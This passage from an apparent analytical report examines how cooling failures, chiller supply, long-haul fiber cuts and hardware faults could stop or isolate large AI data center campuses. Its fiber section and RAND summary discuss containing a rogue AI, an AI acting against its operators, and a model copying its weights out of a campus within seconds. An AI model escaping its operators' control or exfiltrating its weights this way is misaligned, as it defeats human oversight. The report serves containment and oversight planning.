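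A pump or fan failure would have an effect much sooner. If the fans at one building stopped while the pumps kept running, 0.4 GW of heat would warm the building's 2.5 million gallons of water by 10°C in about 16 minutes. Oracle told regulators in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) that the campus will need a dedicated team to maintain its electrical, mechanical, server and network systems. A technician who switched off the pumps could stop the servers within minutes, whereas refusing to sell Oracle a replacement pump would have no effect until the spares ran out.

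## When cooling equipment stops: the Abilene outage of January 2026

In January 2026, winter weather disabled liquid-cooling equipment at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and data center buildings reportedly stayed offline for days, though no one had withheld water. Abilene recirculates its cooling liquid through sealed loops, as Project Jupiter will. Oracle expected maintenance to use about 12,625 gallons of water per building a year, roughly two tanker loads, according to a fact sheet from Rep. Arrington's office (2025).

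The developer Crusoe builds and leases out the campus, while Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The site has a 360.5 MW gas plant for backup, according to the supercomputing engineer Glenn K. Lockwood. The finished campus couldn't run off-grid at full load, because its computers alone draw 824 MW. The outage is still relevant because even a campus with a perfectly reliable power supply needs the same kind of cooling equipment.

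### What Bloomberg reported and how Oracle answered

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) first reported the outage on March 6, citing people familiar with the matter. The story was mainly about a dropped plan to enlarge the campus. The other accounts repeat Bloomberg's. Suresh (2026), in *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site*, dates the outage only to "earlier this year." The newsletter PowerStack puts it in January, when a winter storm strained the Texas grid.

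Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which tracks the site by satellite, estimates that only Buildings 1 and 2 were operating in January, with 206 MW of computers between them. Fortune (2026) still counted two completed buildings in late March. Retellings of the outage nevertheless say that "several" or "many" buildings went offline. Bloomberg's sources may have included buildings where crews were still installing and testing equipment. If both working buildings stopped completely, OpenAI temporarily lost all its operating computing capacity at Abilene, the equivalent of about 255,000 H100s.

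Oracle and Crusoe told Bloomberg that their relationship was solid and the site was progressing quickly. On March 9, Oracle posted that recent coverage of Abilene was "false and incorrect" and that the two companies were "operating in lockstep." The next morning, it posted that the site was on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* notes that Oracle never addressed whether it had dropped the expansion. The quoted parts of its posts don't mention the outage either.

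The evidence for the outage comes from one news organization's unnamed sources, and the general denial did not dispute this particular claim. The outage probably happened. The accounts differ on whose relationship it damaged. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* names OpenAI and Crusoe, while the others name Oracle and Crusoe. The others are more likely to be right, since Oracle is Crusoe's tenant.

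Neither company has said which equipment failed, how many servers stopped, how long the repairs took or whether they required new parts. Cold can disable cooling equipment when water expands as it freezes and splits a coil, when ice blocks a fan, or when a frozen sensor makes the controls shut down a working machine. A technician can thaw a sensor in minutes, but replacing many split coils could take weeks and would depend on the manufacturer for parts.

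### The equipment between the chip and the air

Heat leaves a large AI building through two liquid loops. One carries clean liquid through the servers, and the other carries the building's water to the outdoor equipment. The loops exchange heat in *coolant distribution units* (CDUs), cabinets that each contain pumps and a heat exchanger and serve a group of racks. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels above the chips from dirt in the larger pipes.

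The last step may use a dry cooler or a chiller. In a chiller, a fluid called a refrigerant boils at low pressure and takes heat from the water. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans carry the heat away as the vapor turns back to liquid. This lets a chiller cool water below the outdoor temperature.

| Equipment | What a failure does | Usual spare capacity |
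|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a chip | A clog overheats one chip; a leak can stop a server or a rack | None on the chip; the operator moves the work to another server |
| CDU | The racks it serves overheat in seconds if its pumps stop | A second pump inside, and sometimes a spare unit |
| Building pumps | The CDUs have nowhere to send their heat, so racks overheat within a minute or so | One or two extra pumps |
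| Chillers or dry coolers | The building's water warms over minutes | One or two extra machines, or more in a large group |
| Controls | Pumps, valves and fans across a whole building can stop or run wrongly | Duplicate controllers and manual switches |

Cooling causes only a small share of the interruptions in the training runs Meta has published, but a single cooling failure can stop every server in a building. A site with N+2 cooling has two more chillers than the number it needs at full load (N), so one can break down while technicians service another.

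Spare machines help much less when the same event hits all of them. On a day when Chicago fell to -8°F (-22°C), an operator in a large data center building there lost six chillers at once, and a customer's connection was down for more than 16 hours. In the NANOG forum thread *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating*, network engineers wondered how anyone could lose six together. Winter weather may also have disabled machines together in Abilene, since identical machines exposed to the same wind are likely to fail in the same way.

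### Eleven minutes with the pumps running, seconds without

How long the servers last depends on how much liquid is absorbing their heat. Each Project Jupiter building will hold 2.5 million gallons, or about 9.5 million kilograms. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, so warming all of it by 10°C takes about 400 billion joules. If a building used a quarter of the campus's full 2.45 GW, it would produce about 610 million joules of heat a second. With the pumps running and no heat leaving the building, the water would warm by 10°C in about 11 minutes. (It would take 16 minutes at the lower output that Oracle has proposed.)

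This assumes that the water mixes perfectly, that all the heat goes into it, and that the servers can tolerate a 10°C rise. Metal pipes would absorb a little heat and add some time, but uneven mixing would reduce the time for some racks. A building at Abilene holds about 103 MW of computers, so if its loops contained a million gallons, the same rise would take about 26 minutes.

If the building's pumps stopped while the CDUs kept running, only the liquid in the server loops would absorb heat. If ten racks drawing 140 kW each shared 1,000 liters, that liquid would warm by 10°C in 30 seconds. If the CDU pumps stopped too, each rack would have only the liquid inside it, and 30 liters would warm by 10°C in about 9 seconds. The chips would heat up even faster, because most of that liquid sits in hoses and pipes away from them. Modern processors slow down and then switch off before heat destroys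 them, so the servers would probably stop suddenly with little permanent damage.

Figures from the chiller manufacturer Trane (2024) offer a partial check on the calculation. Once power returns, one of its chillers takes about 160 seconds to reach 80% of its previous output with a fast-restart feature, and 15 minutes without it. In the 610 MW building, the water would warm by up to 2.5°C during the fast restart and up to 14°C during the slow one. The existence of a feature that saves about 12 minutes suggests that delays of this length matter to buyers, which is consistent with the calculation.

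A campus can't stockpile cooling the way it can stockpile water. Some data centers keep tanks of chilled water to cover a restart, but absorbing a day's heat from a 610 MW building, with the same 10°C rise, would take about 330 million gallons. That is more than four times the capacity of the pond that would hold a month's water for Project Matador. Operators therefore rely on spare machines and on people who can get stopped machines running again.

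### Sydney, 2023: thirteen chillers to restart by hand

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney, and the voltage on the utility line dipped. Chillers shut down across the site. Some restarted automatically, but 13 didn't, so technicians had to go up to the roofs and reset them one at a time.

By the time the technicians reached the last five chillers, the chillers' water loop was so hot that a safety mechanism kept them from starting, to protect them from heat damage. These five cooled two server halls that needed at least four chillers and normally had seven, including two on standby. Only one of the standby chillers worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*.

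The technicians couldn't start the chillers until the water that the chillers normally cooled had cooled down. They solved this by shutting down the servers that were heating the water. The times below come from Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) and from Microsoft's final review, which Data Center Dynamics quotes at length.

| Time after the voltage dip | What happened |
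|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Five chillers had failed to restart |
| 1 hour 49 minutes | Monitoring systems reported failures in storage and databases |
| 2 hours 34 minutes | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers had failed |
| 2 hours 53 minutes | Staff began shutting down the remaining equipment in the two halls |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | The chillers were running again |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | The halls were back to normal temperatures |
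| 6 hours 29 minutes | All the equipment had power |
| 14 hours | Most services had recovered |

The halls lasted almost three hours, far longer than the 11 minutes calculated above. One chiller was still working, and the ordinary cloud servers inside presumably produced much less heat for the amount of water and air around them. Technicians would have had far less time with a hall of modern AI racks.

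After the cooling was restored, technicians still had to repair some of the storage hardware, which the heat had damaged. Because those machines were offline, their diagnostic software couldn't identify the faulty parts, so technicians removed and reinstalled components one by one until they found what was stopping each machine from starting. They replaced several components, and in some cases temporarily reinstalled the faulty originals to recover the data. Some services weren't fully restored until September 3.

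Microsoft first blamed the slow recovery partly on a shortage of staff at the site, according to The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023). It had three people available to reset chillers that night and temporarily raised the number to seven. In its final review, Microsoft concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the hottest halls. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data centers in the region, argued that the software should have restarted the chillers without anyone having to go to the roof. Microsoft has since changed the software.

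Hughes is probably right about this fault, and the fix reduces the campus's dependence on people. But software can restart a chiller only if it still works. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, who had been through a similar failure, told Data Center Dynamics that sites still rely heavily on technicians in an emergency, even as automation improves.

### Aurora, 2025: cold weather and a mistaken procedure

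Two years later, technicians themselves caused an outage at a data center in Aurora, Illinois. CyrusOne owns the building, which houses the main trading systems of CME Group, operator of one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The day before Thanksgiving 2025, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the procedure for draining them, and the cooling system became overloaded.

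CME said the first attempts to fix the problem eventually led several chillers to fail, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Trading in products from gold to interest rates stopped on November 28 for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne said the building never lost power.

The site also had spare cooling, described as N+2 in the headline of de Wet (2025), *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*. But the building was about 20 years old and lacked basic automatic temperature controls that could have overridden the mistake, according to industry executives quoted in a Bloomberg story that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. CyrusOne brought in more equipment, its top engineers and its chief executive to get the cooling working again. Dey reported for Reuters that the company later installed more backup cooling.

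CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to move its trading there, because the information it had suggested the outage would be short. The operator of an AI campus might make the same mistake. Moving a big training job is slow, so an operator who keeps expecting repairs within an hour may wait all day.

### Who could withhold the technicians

The people who run a data center's cooling often work for another company. CyrusOne has outsourced facility operations at roughly 50 North American data centers to the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL), a decision that divided its executives. John Booth, a British data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that operators also often hire outside firms for emergencies, which promise to respond within four hours. In Sydney, the servers were off in less than three hours, so a contractor could have kept that promise and still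 arrived after the shutdown.

If a contractor withdrew its staff from a campus, the computers wouldn't stop that day. The pumps and chillers would keep running until an event the controls couldn't handle, perhaps a voltage dip the next week or a hard freeze the next winter. The servers could then stop within minutes, and they would stay off until someone competent arrived. The operator couldn't predict when this would happen, but could use the time before it to hire replacements.

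Technicians who stayed on site could exert pressure much faster. The Aurora crew accidentally stopped a major exchange by setting the cooling towers incorrectly. Someone who wanted to stop an AI campus could shut off its pumps, though the operator could restart them almost as quickly if they were undamaged and another technician was nearby. Whoever controls the cooling software might be able to shut off the pumps remotely, or prevent someone else from doing so.

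Even a campus that generates its own power could need people to restore cooling. On August 29, 2025, a battery backup unit failed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The diesel generators started, but the failure had already shut down all the chillers and water pumps, according to the lab's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). Staff began turning off computers to reduce the heat. Before the cooling could restart, people had to trace the fault to a blown inverter and route power around it. We assume that the generators never stop, but the wires and batteries between them and the pumps can still fail.

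### Replacing a chiller

The biggest makers of large chillers are Trane, Carrier and Johnson Controls, which do most of their business in the United States, and Japan's Daikin. Large pumps come from firms such as Grundfos in Denmark and Xylem in the United States. All of them have competitors, so a company that refused to sell to a campus would probably only lose the order. Some parts come from fewer suppliers. For example, several chiller brands buy compressors from the Danish firm Danfoss.

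Manufacturers build most large chillers to order. With so many data centers under construction, a buyer may wait many months for one, sometimes more than a year. Rental companies can deliver smaller chillers on trailers within days, but a building with 100 MW of computers would need dozens of them to replace all its cooling.

Still, a campus would rarely need to replace all its chillers at once. Suppose an Abilene building needs 52 chillers, each removing 2 MW of heat, and has five spares. If one chiller in 20 broke down each year and needed a part from outside, the building would lose about three a year. The spares would last nearly two years, and each loss after that would reduce the building's computing by about 2% on a hot day. Technicians could delay these losses by taking parts from broken chillers. An embargo on chillers would therefore take years to do much damage, unless a storm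 had already wrecked many of them.

Routine maintenance matters sooner. Technicians check for refrigerant leaks, clean the outdoor coils and replace worn sensors and fan motors. According to Cirrascale's customer notice *MDW01* (2025), one Chicago data center set aside almost four weeks in November 2025 for a quarterly chiller inspection. Cirrascale expected no effect on customers because the site had a spare chiller.

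The refrigerant circulates in a sealed circuit and can last for years if nothing leaks. American law allows only certified technicians to open that circuit, and the government is reducing the supply of many common refrigerants because they warm the climate. But a campus could easily store cylinders of refrigerant and the chemicals that protect its coolant.

### Servers that can run on warmer water

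Some new campuses may need few chillers. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's Vera Rubin systems could run on water at 45°C (113°F), so data centers using them wouldn't need chillers. In most climates, dry coolers can supply water at that temperature nearly all year.

Dry coolers alone are less certain to be enough on a hot Texas afternoon. If they bring the building's water to within 3°C of the air temperature and the CDU's heat exchanger adds another 2°C, the servers get 45°C liquid when the air is at 40°C. But getting that close takes large coolers and a lot of airflow. With gaps of 6°C and 3°C, which need less equipment, the air can't be hotter than 36°C if the liquid is to stay at or below 45°C. Abilene's average high in July is about 35°C, so many summer afternoons would exceed that limit. The operator could then run a few chillers, spray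 water on the coolers or slow the computers down until evening.

Chillers would still be useful in rooms with batteries, network switches and storage, because that equipment and the people who work near it often rely on cool air. A campus with Vera Rubin servers might therefore have a small group of chillers for those rooms and dry coolers for everything else.

A campus without chillers would need no compressors or refrigerant for its main cooling, and hot water couldn't prevent a restart as it did at Microsoft. A dry cooler's fans can restart in seconds at any water temperature the pipes can withstand. But the servers would start with warmer liquid, so they might tolerate a rise of only a few degrees before slowing down. A 5°C limit on that rise would cut the 11 minutes in the Jupiter example to about five and a half. A rack would still overheat within seconds if the pumps stopped.

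## Long-distance fiber: Microsoft's Fairwater network

A cut fiber cable, unlike a cooling failure, leaves a campus's GPUs running, so its effect depends on their workload. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses probably depend on their cables more than most, because the company built them to train models together over a private optical network.

The first Fairwater campus is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The second, near Atlanta, is roughly 700 miles away and began operating in October 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that its first building in Mount Pleasant was fully operational, with nearly 550 full-time employees. It expects to finish a second building there in 2028.

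According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid power and did without on-site generation for the GPUs, so a power cut would stop them almost immediately. Although Atlanta isn't off-grid, its fiber link is a useful example because it is well documented and an off-grid campus that trained jointly with a distant one would need the same kind of link.

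### What 120,000 fiber miles means

Microsoft calls the private network its AI WAN (wide area network). The company added 120,000 fiber miles for it across the United States in one year, increasing its total mileage by more than 25%. Some of the cables were new, and Microsoft repurposed others it had acquired years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

A fiber mile is one mile of a single glass strand, and a cable can hold hundreds of strands. Tarre (2026) reports in *Zayo expands Corning fibre deal as AI demand surges* that the network company Zayo has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 miles of route. That is an average of about 143 strands along each mile. If Microsoft had put all its additional fiber on one 700-mile route, the route would have had only about 171 strands.

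### How light crosses 700 miles

A *transceiver* at each campus turns electrical signals into pulses of infrared light and turns incoming pulses back into electrical signals. Transceivers that use slightly different wavelengths can share a strand. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a pair of strands, one for each direction, carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s), or about 51 terabits a second (Tb/s) each way. The light takes a little under 6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles, and somewhat longer in practice because cables rarely run straight.

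Glass fiber absorbs some of the light it carries, so network companies build small amplifier sites about every 50 miles to boost the signal. Zayo's 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, has 13, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*.

Amplifiers need electricity, which usually comes from the local utility, with batteries and often a generator as backup. A campus could therefore generate all its own power and still depend on the public grid at a dozen places along its fiber route. If a blackout lasted longer than the backup power at one site and no crew could refuel the generator, that route would go down.

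Most long-haul cables run underground in plastic pipes called conduits, often beside highways, railroads or pipelines. The cable's owner needs a *right of way*, or permission to cross someone else's land. A campus operator can build its own route or lease unused strands, known as *dark fiber*, from a company such as Zayo. A customer that leases dark fiber typically supplies the transceivers, while the owner maintains the cable and the amplifier sites.

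Careless digging is a common cause of cable breaks. To find a break, the owner sends a pulse of light down a strand and times the reflection from the broken end. A crew then drives to the spot, digs up the cable, inserts a new length and melts the strands together, often 12 at a time. The repair usually takes between several hours and a day. Anyone who wanted a longer outage would have to keep the crew away or keep cutting the cable.

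### How much data has to cross

When two campuses train one model together, each holds a full copy and processes a different share of the data. After each step, each campus has a list of proposed adjustments, called *gradients*, to the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes). The campuses exchange and combine their gradients, then apply the same update to both copies.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper from Meta (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), mentions a model with 2 trillion parameters and training steps of about 20 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 4 terabytes (TB), or 32 trillion bits. Sending them every 20 seconds takes 1.6 Tb/s each way, the capacity of two of the 64 channels on one pair of strands.

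This figure is a minimum because it assumes the exchange can continue throughout the step while the GPUs keep calculating. If the campuses had to finish the exchange in one second, they would need 32 Tb/s, which still fits on one fiber pair.

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites that exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second. Each link would need 6,000 Tb/s, or about 120 fiber pairs. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so a company that can afford the campuses can easily afford spare fiber.

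Serving text takes far less bandwidth. Models read and write in *tokens*, short pieces of text that average about four characters in English. A million tokens a second, enough for about 200,000 people reading at normal speed, is about 32 megabits a second (Mb/s), or a few times that with formatting and encryption.

One 72-GPU rack can process up to 865,000 tokens a second, according to a Microsoft figure in Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. At that rate, the text processed by 100,000 GPUs would need about 40 Gb/s, a twentieth of one channel. Images and video would need more.

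A checkpoint is a saved copy from which a training job can restart. It is larger than a set of gradients but less urgent to send. It contains the parameters, along with running averages and other numbers that the training software uses to decide the next adjustment. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB for the 2-trillion-parameter model. Meta saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but an operator that wanted only a daily copy at another site could send it much more slowly.

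| Traffic | Amount | Time allowed | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, in each direction | 4 TB | 20 seconds | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Checkpoint | 28 TB | 33 minutes | 112 Gb/s |
| Checkpoint | 28 TB | One day | 2.6 Gb/s |
| A million tokens of text | 4 megabytes | 1 second | 32 Mb/s |

### Training with less fiber

Researchers have found ways to train across distant sites with much less traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the bandwidth that two data centers would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with five-second steps. Keeping the processors busy 90% of the time takes 37 Gb/s with ordinary data sharing and 0.59 Gb/s with the new method. Compressing the shared numbers to 4 bits each reduces that to 0.15 Gb/s.

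*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, with results that matched training in one data center. If the savings hold for a 2-trillion-parameter model, two campuses could train it together over links carrying tens of gigabits a second.

Such a job would also survive a fiber cut better. Each site would keep working alone, and if one dropped out, the others would lose only the work it had done since the last exchange. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that even the largest models could in principle be trained over ordinary internet connections, although home connections typically upload at only about 60 Mb/s. It also concludes that anyone relying on those connections is unlikely to gather enough computing power to match the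 leading companies this decade.

### What a cut would stop

If two campuses exchanged gradients after every training step, cutting all the links between them would stall the training job within about 20 seconds. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explained in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the process leaves the rest of the GPUs idle.

The operator wouldn't have to leave them idle for long, since each campus has a full copy of the model and either could continue the job alone, though more slowly. If both continued, their copies would diverge, so the operator would probably keep one and give the other campus different work. Some software can do part of this automatically. Meta's, for example, can drop a group of servers that stops responding and continue with the others.

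Fairwater may depend on the link even less than that. Data Center Frontier expects pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to stay mostly on one campus. Other campuses could do work that tolerates delay, such as testing the model or generating practice material for it. Microsoft puts more emphasis on training a single model across several sites, but hasn't published how much of its training works that way.

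Service to users outside the campus would stop immediately. A one-gigawatt campus would lose about $30 million in revenue for each day without customers, which would put pressure on a company that sells access to its models. But an AI system acting against its operators wouldn't necessarily need customers.

A training job inside one campus could keep running for months without an outside connection if its data was already there. A large model might train on 30 trillion tokens of text, or about 120 TB, which fits on six large hard drives. AI agents on the campus could also keep writing programs and testing them on its servers. Outsiders who control the fiber can therefore restrict a campus's contact with the rest of the world more than the work it does internally.

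A job might stop anyway if it relied on something at another site, such as the software that assigns work to servers or checks passwords. An operator that expected to lose its connection could keep copies of that software on the campus.

Cutting the fiber can also make a campus harder to control. Engineers in another city could no longer monitor the servers or shut them down. Staff on the campus would have to shut the servers down, so anyone planning a cut should first make sure that those staff are present, willing and able to do so.

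### Other ways out of the campus

When a cable breaks, traffic usually shifts to another route within seconds if the operator has paid for one. Zayo's Umatilla-Reno line, for instance, gives customers an alternative to the crowded corridor along Interstate 5. Spare conduits in the same trench don't help if an excavator cuts through all of them.

A campus is easier to isolate near its fence, where the fiber routes meet at a few entrances, than by tracking down cables across several states. The operator could also switch off its own network equipment. If it refused, the companies that own the leased fiber could turn off their amplifiers, perhaps under a court order. Microsoft owns some of its cables, so fewer outside companies could do this.

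A replacement may be quick to find where other companies have unused strands. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that big cloud companies could use America's large stock of unused ("dark") fiber for training across distant sites. One fiber owner's refusal would then block the connection only if the other owners on that route also refused or had no strands left.

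Satellite links avoid the cables but are much slower. An ordinary satellite internet terminal might upload 30 Mb/s. That is far too slow for exchanging 4 TB of gradients every 20 seconds, but it could carry nearly a million tokens of text a second, or instructions to another AI system. Copying the 2-trillion-parameter model's weights, without the rest of the checkpoint, would take about 12 days over one terminal and less over several.

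The satellite company could normally disconnect the terminals. At Colossus, though, SpaceX owns the campus and also runs the Starlink satellite network. Someone who cut the fiber there would still have to jam the signals, remove the antennas or get SpaceX to cooperate.

People can also carry data out. The model's weights would fit on a pocket-sized 4 TB drive, so isolating a campus completely would require searching everyone who left.

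### What RAND concluded about disconnecting an AI

A RAND study looked at disconnection on a far larger scale. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet to contain an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He considers three methods:

- **Routing:** The largest networks would withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are outside the United States.
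- **Names:** The operators of the internet's central directory, which helps turn website names into numerical addresses, would shut it down. Nine of the 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections:** Crews would disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private fiber and satellites would remain.

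Vermeer concludes that even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate. Private links like Microsoft's would also be among the hardest for a government to disrupt by attacking the internet's public routing or domain name system.

He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to data centers. These are much more practical against a single campus, which has a limited number of cables. An off-grid campus has no grid power to cut, so disconnecting its fiber becomes more important as a first response.

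The disconnection would have to come before the AI copied itself elsewhere. A single 800 Gb/s channel could carry 4 TB of weights out of the campus in 40 seconds. Someone who waited for proof that a copy was leaving would almost certainly act too late, unless the operator had already limited how much data could go out.

### Fiber supply in 2026

Demand for long-haul fiber is growing quickly, though many of the figures come from companies that sell it. Zayo reports that demand for its long-haul dark fiber doubled in 2025. It plans to add 15,000 route miles by 2030, more than 8,000 of them in a project with Nvidia. About 3,000 miles of that project will be new routes, and the rest will add capacity along existing ones.

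Bill Long, a Zayo executive, said in Fierce Network's *Zayo's long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* that customers are using up capacity much sooner than the ten years Zayo had planned for. He said the new routes will have room for about 20,000 strands. The huge training run that Epoch AI imagined would need only about 240 of them on each link.

Suppliers and buyers disagree about whether fiber is in short supply. By early 2026, buyers were waiting more than 60 weeks for ribbon fiber, a type that lets crews join many strands at once, according to Lightwave's *Corning's CEO says there's enough fiber in the world to meet demand*. The head of Corning, a leading American manufacturer, disputes that the world is short of fiber, though he has an interest in reassuring customers. Corning plans to expand its American fiber production by more than 50%, but that won't shorten the wait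 until the new capacity is running.

The biggest AI companies are well placed to get the fiber they need. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers are consuming fiber optic cable faster than suppliers can* reports that Meta signed a $6 billion supply agreement with Corning in January. Amazon also has a multi-billion-dollar deal with Corning, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon and Corning in Multi-Billion-Dollar Fiber Infrastructure Deal in North Carolina*. An industry source quoted in Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers flex fiber muscle as telcos watch supply lines shift* said manufacturers were giving these buyers priority over telephone companies.

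The equipment at the ends of the cable is scarce too. Ciena, which makes optical networking gear, told investors it was "essentially sold out" for the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Three of the largest cloud companies had ordered its equipment for training AI models across several sites (Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar*).

The glass itself is cheap, at about $6.30 per fiber-kilometer according to Tom's Hardware, up roughly 70% from the low in 2021. At that price, the strands in Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles would cost about $1.2 million, excluding assembly into cables. Burying a cable along a 700-mile route would cost about $60 million at the rate Epoch AI uses, and permits and planning can take years.

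Withholding fiber or permits could therefore delay a new link between campuses for a long time but would do little to a working one. A repair crew may need only a few hundred feet of cable, which a network company can keep in stock.

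## How often components fail: Meta's published training runs

If outsiders refuse to sell parts to an AI campus, the refusal affects it only when the parts it already has fail. Meta has published some of the most detailed figures on how often faults stop large training jobs, ranging from once every three hours on 16,384 GPUs to once every 18 minutes on about 100,000.

An *interruption* is any event that stops a training job. *Leto* (2026) notes that some interruptions clear with a restart on the same hardware, so these figures are not a count of broken parts.

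### Why one fault stops every GPU

In *synchronous training*, the usual method for large models, the GPUs have to exchange results before any of them can begin the next step. If one GPU fails, the rest soon stall waiting for its results. The software that connects them typically needs a complete list of participants when it starts, so it can't simply drop the failed GPU, and the whole job has to be restarted.

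Lao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainMover*, obtained average restart times for jobs on 8,192 GPUs from one of the largest cloud providers.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.5 minutes |
| Swap out the faulty server and prepare its replacement | 1.5 minutes |
| Load the last checkpoint | 1.6 minutes |
| Reconnect the GPUs | 1.1 minutes |
| Warm up the training software | 1.8 minutes |
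| Total | 6.5 minutes |

All 8,192 GPUs stop training during these steps, even if the fault affected only one. The restart is this short only because a healthy replacement is already available. Alibaba, for example, keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve.

### What a checkpoint saves

After a restart, the job resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats whatever it had done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but the job loses a little time each time it saves one. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a formula for the share of time lost:

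share lost = *c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

Here *c* is the time lost to saving one checkpoint, *t* is the time between checkpoints, and *M* is the average time between interruptions. The second term includes a 2 because an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when *t* is the square root of 2*cM*. If saving takes 2.5 seconds and an interruption comes every three hours, the best interval is about four minutes, and the job loses about 2% of its time.

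This leaves out the time spent restarting. If each restart takes *r*, the job loses a further *r*/*M* of its time. A five-minute restart every three hours adds just under 3%, which is tolerable for a developer. But as the job gets bigger, *M* shrinks and *r* tends to grow.

### Llama 3 in 2024

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of that training. Of these, 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

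The job used about 21.2 million GPU-hours in those 54 days and had one unexpected interruption for every 50,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for an average of almost six years between interruptions.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, and HBM, the stacked memory packaged with each GPU, caused 72. Meta's table gives the faulty-GPU share as 30.1%, but it should be 35%. This is probably a misprint, since the table's other percentages match their counts. The paper's total for all GPU problems should also be 64% instead of 58.7%.

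Even so, the job made progress for more than 90% of the time that passed, a measure called *effective training time*. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times to keep the job running, and automated systems handled everything else. Technicians presumably still had to repair many of the servers that the software had set aside. Lao and colleagues point out that the job ran inside a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, which left Meta thousands of others to draw on.

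### A later run on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta describe a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. They don't name the model, but it was probably Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 32,000 H100s according to *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026).

This job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, about 40% below Llama 3's rate. The job was twice as large as Llama 3's, so it still stopped about every 2.6 hours. Its effective training time was 95% to 97%.

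The table compares the main causes of unexpected interruptions in the two runs. It uses the corrected percentage for Llama 3's faulty GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later run, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | Not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
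| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Server maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Wrong results, including silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Storage drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Cooling system | Not listed | 2 (0.3%) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 | 678 |

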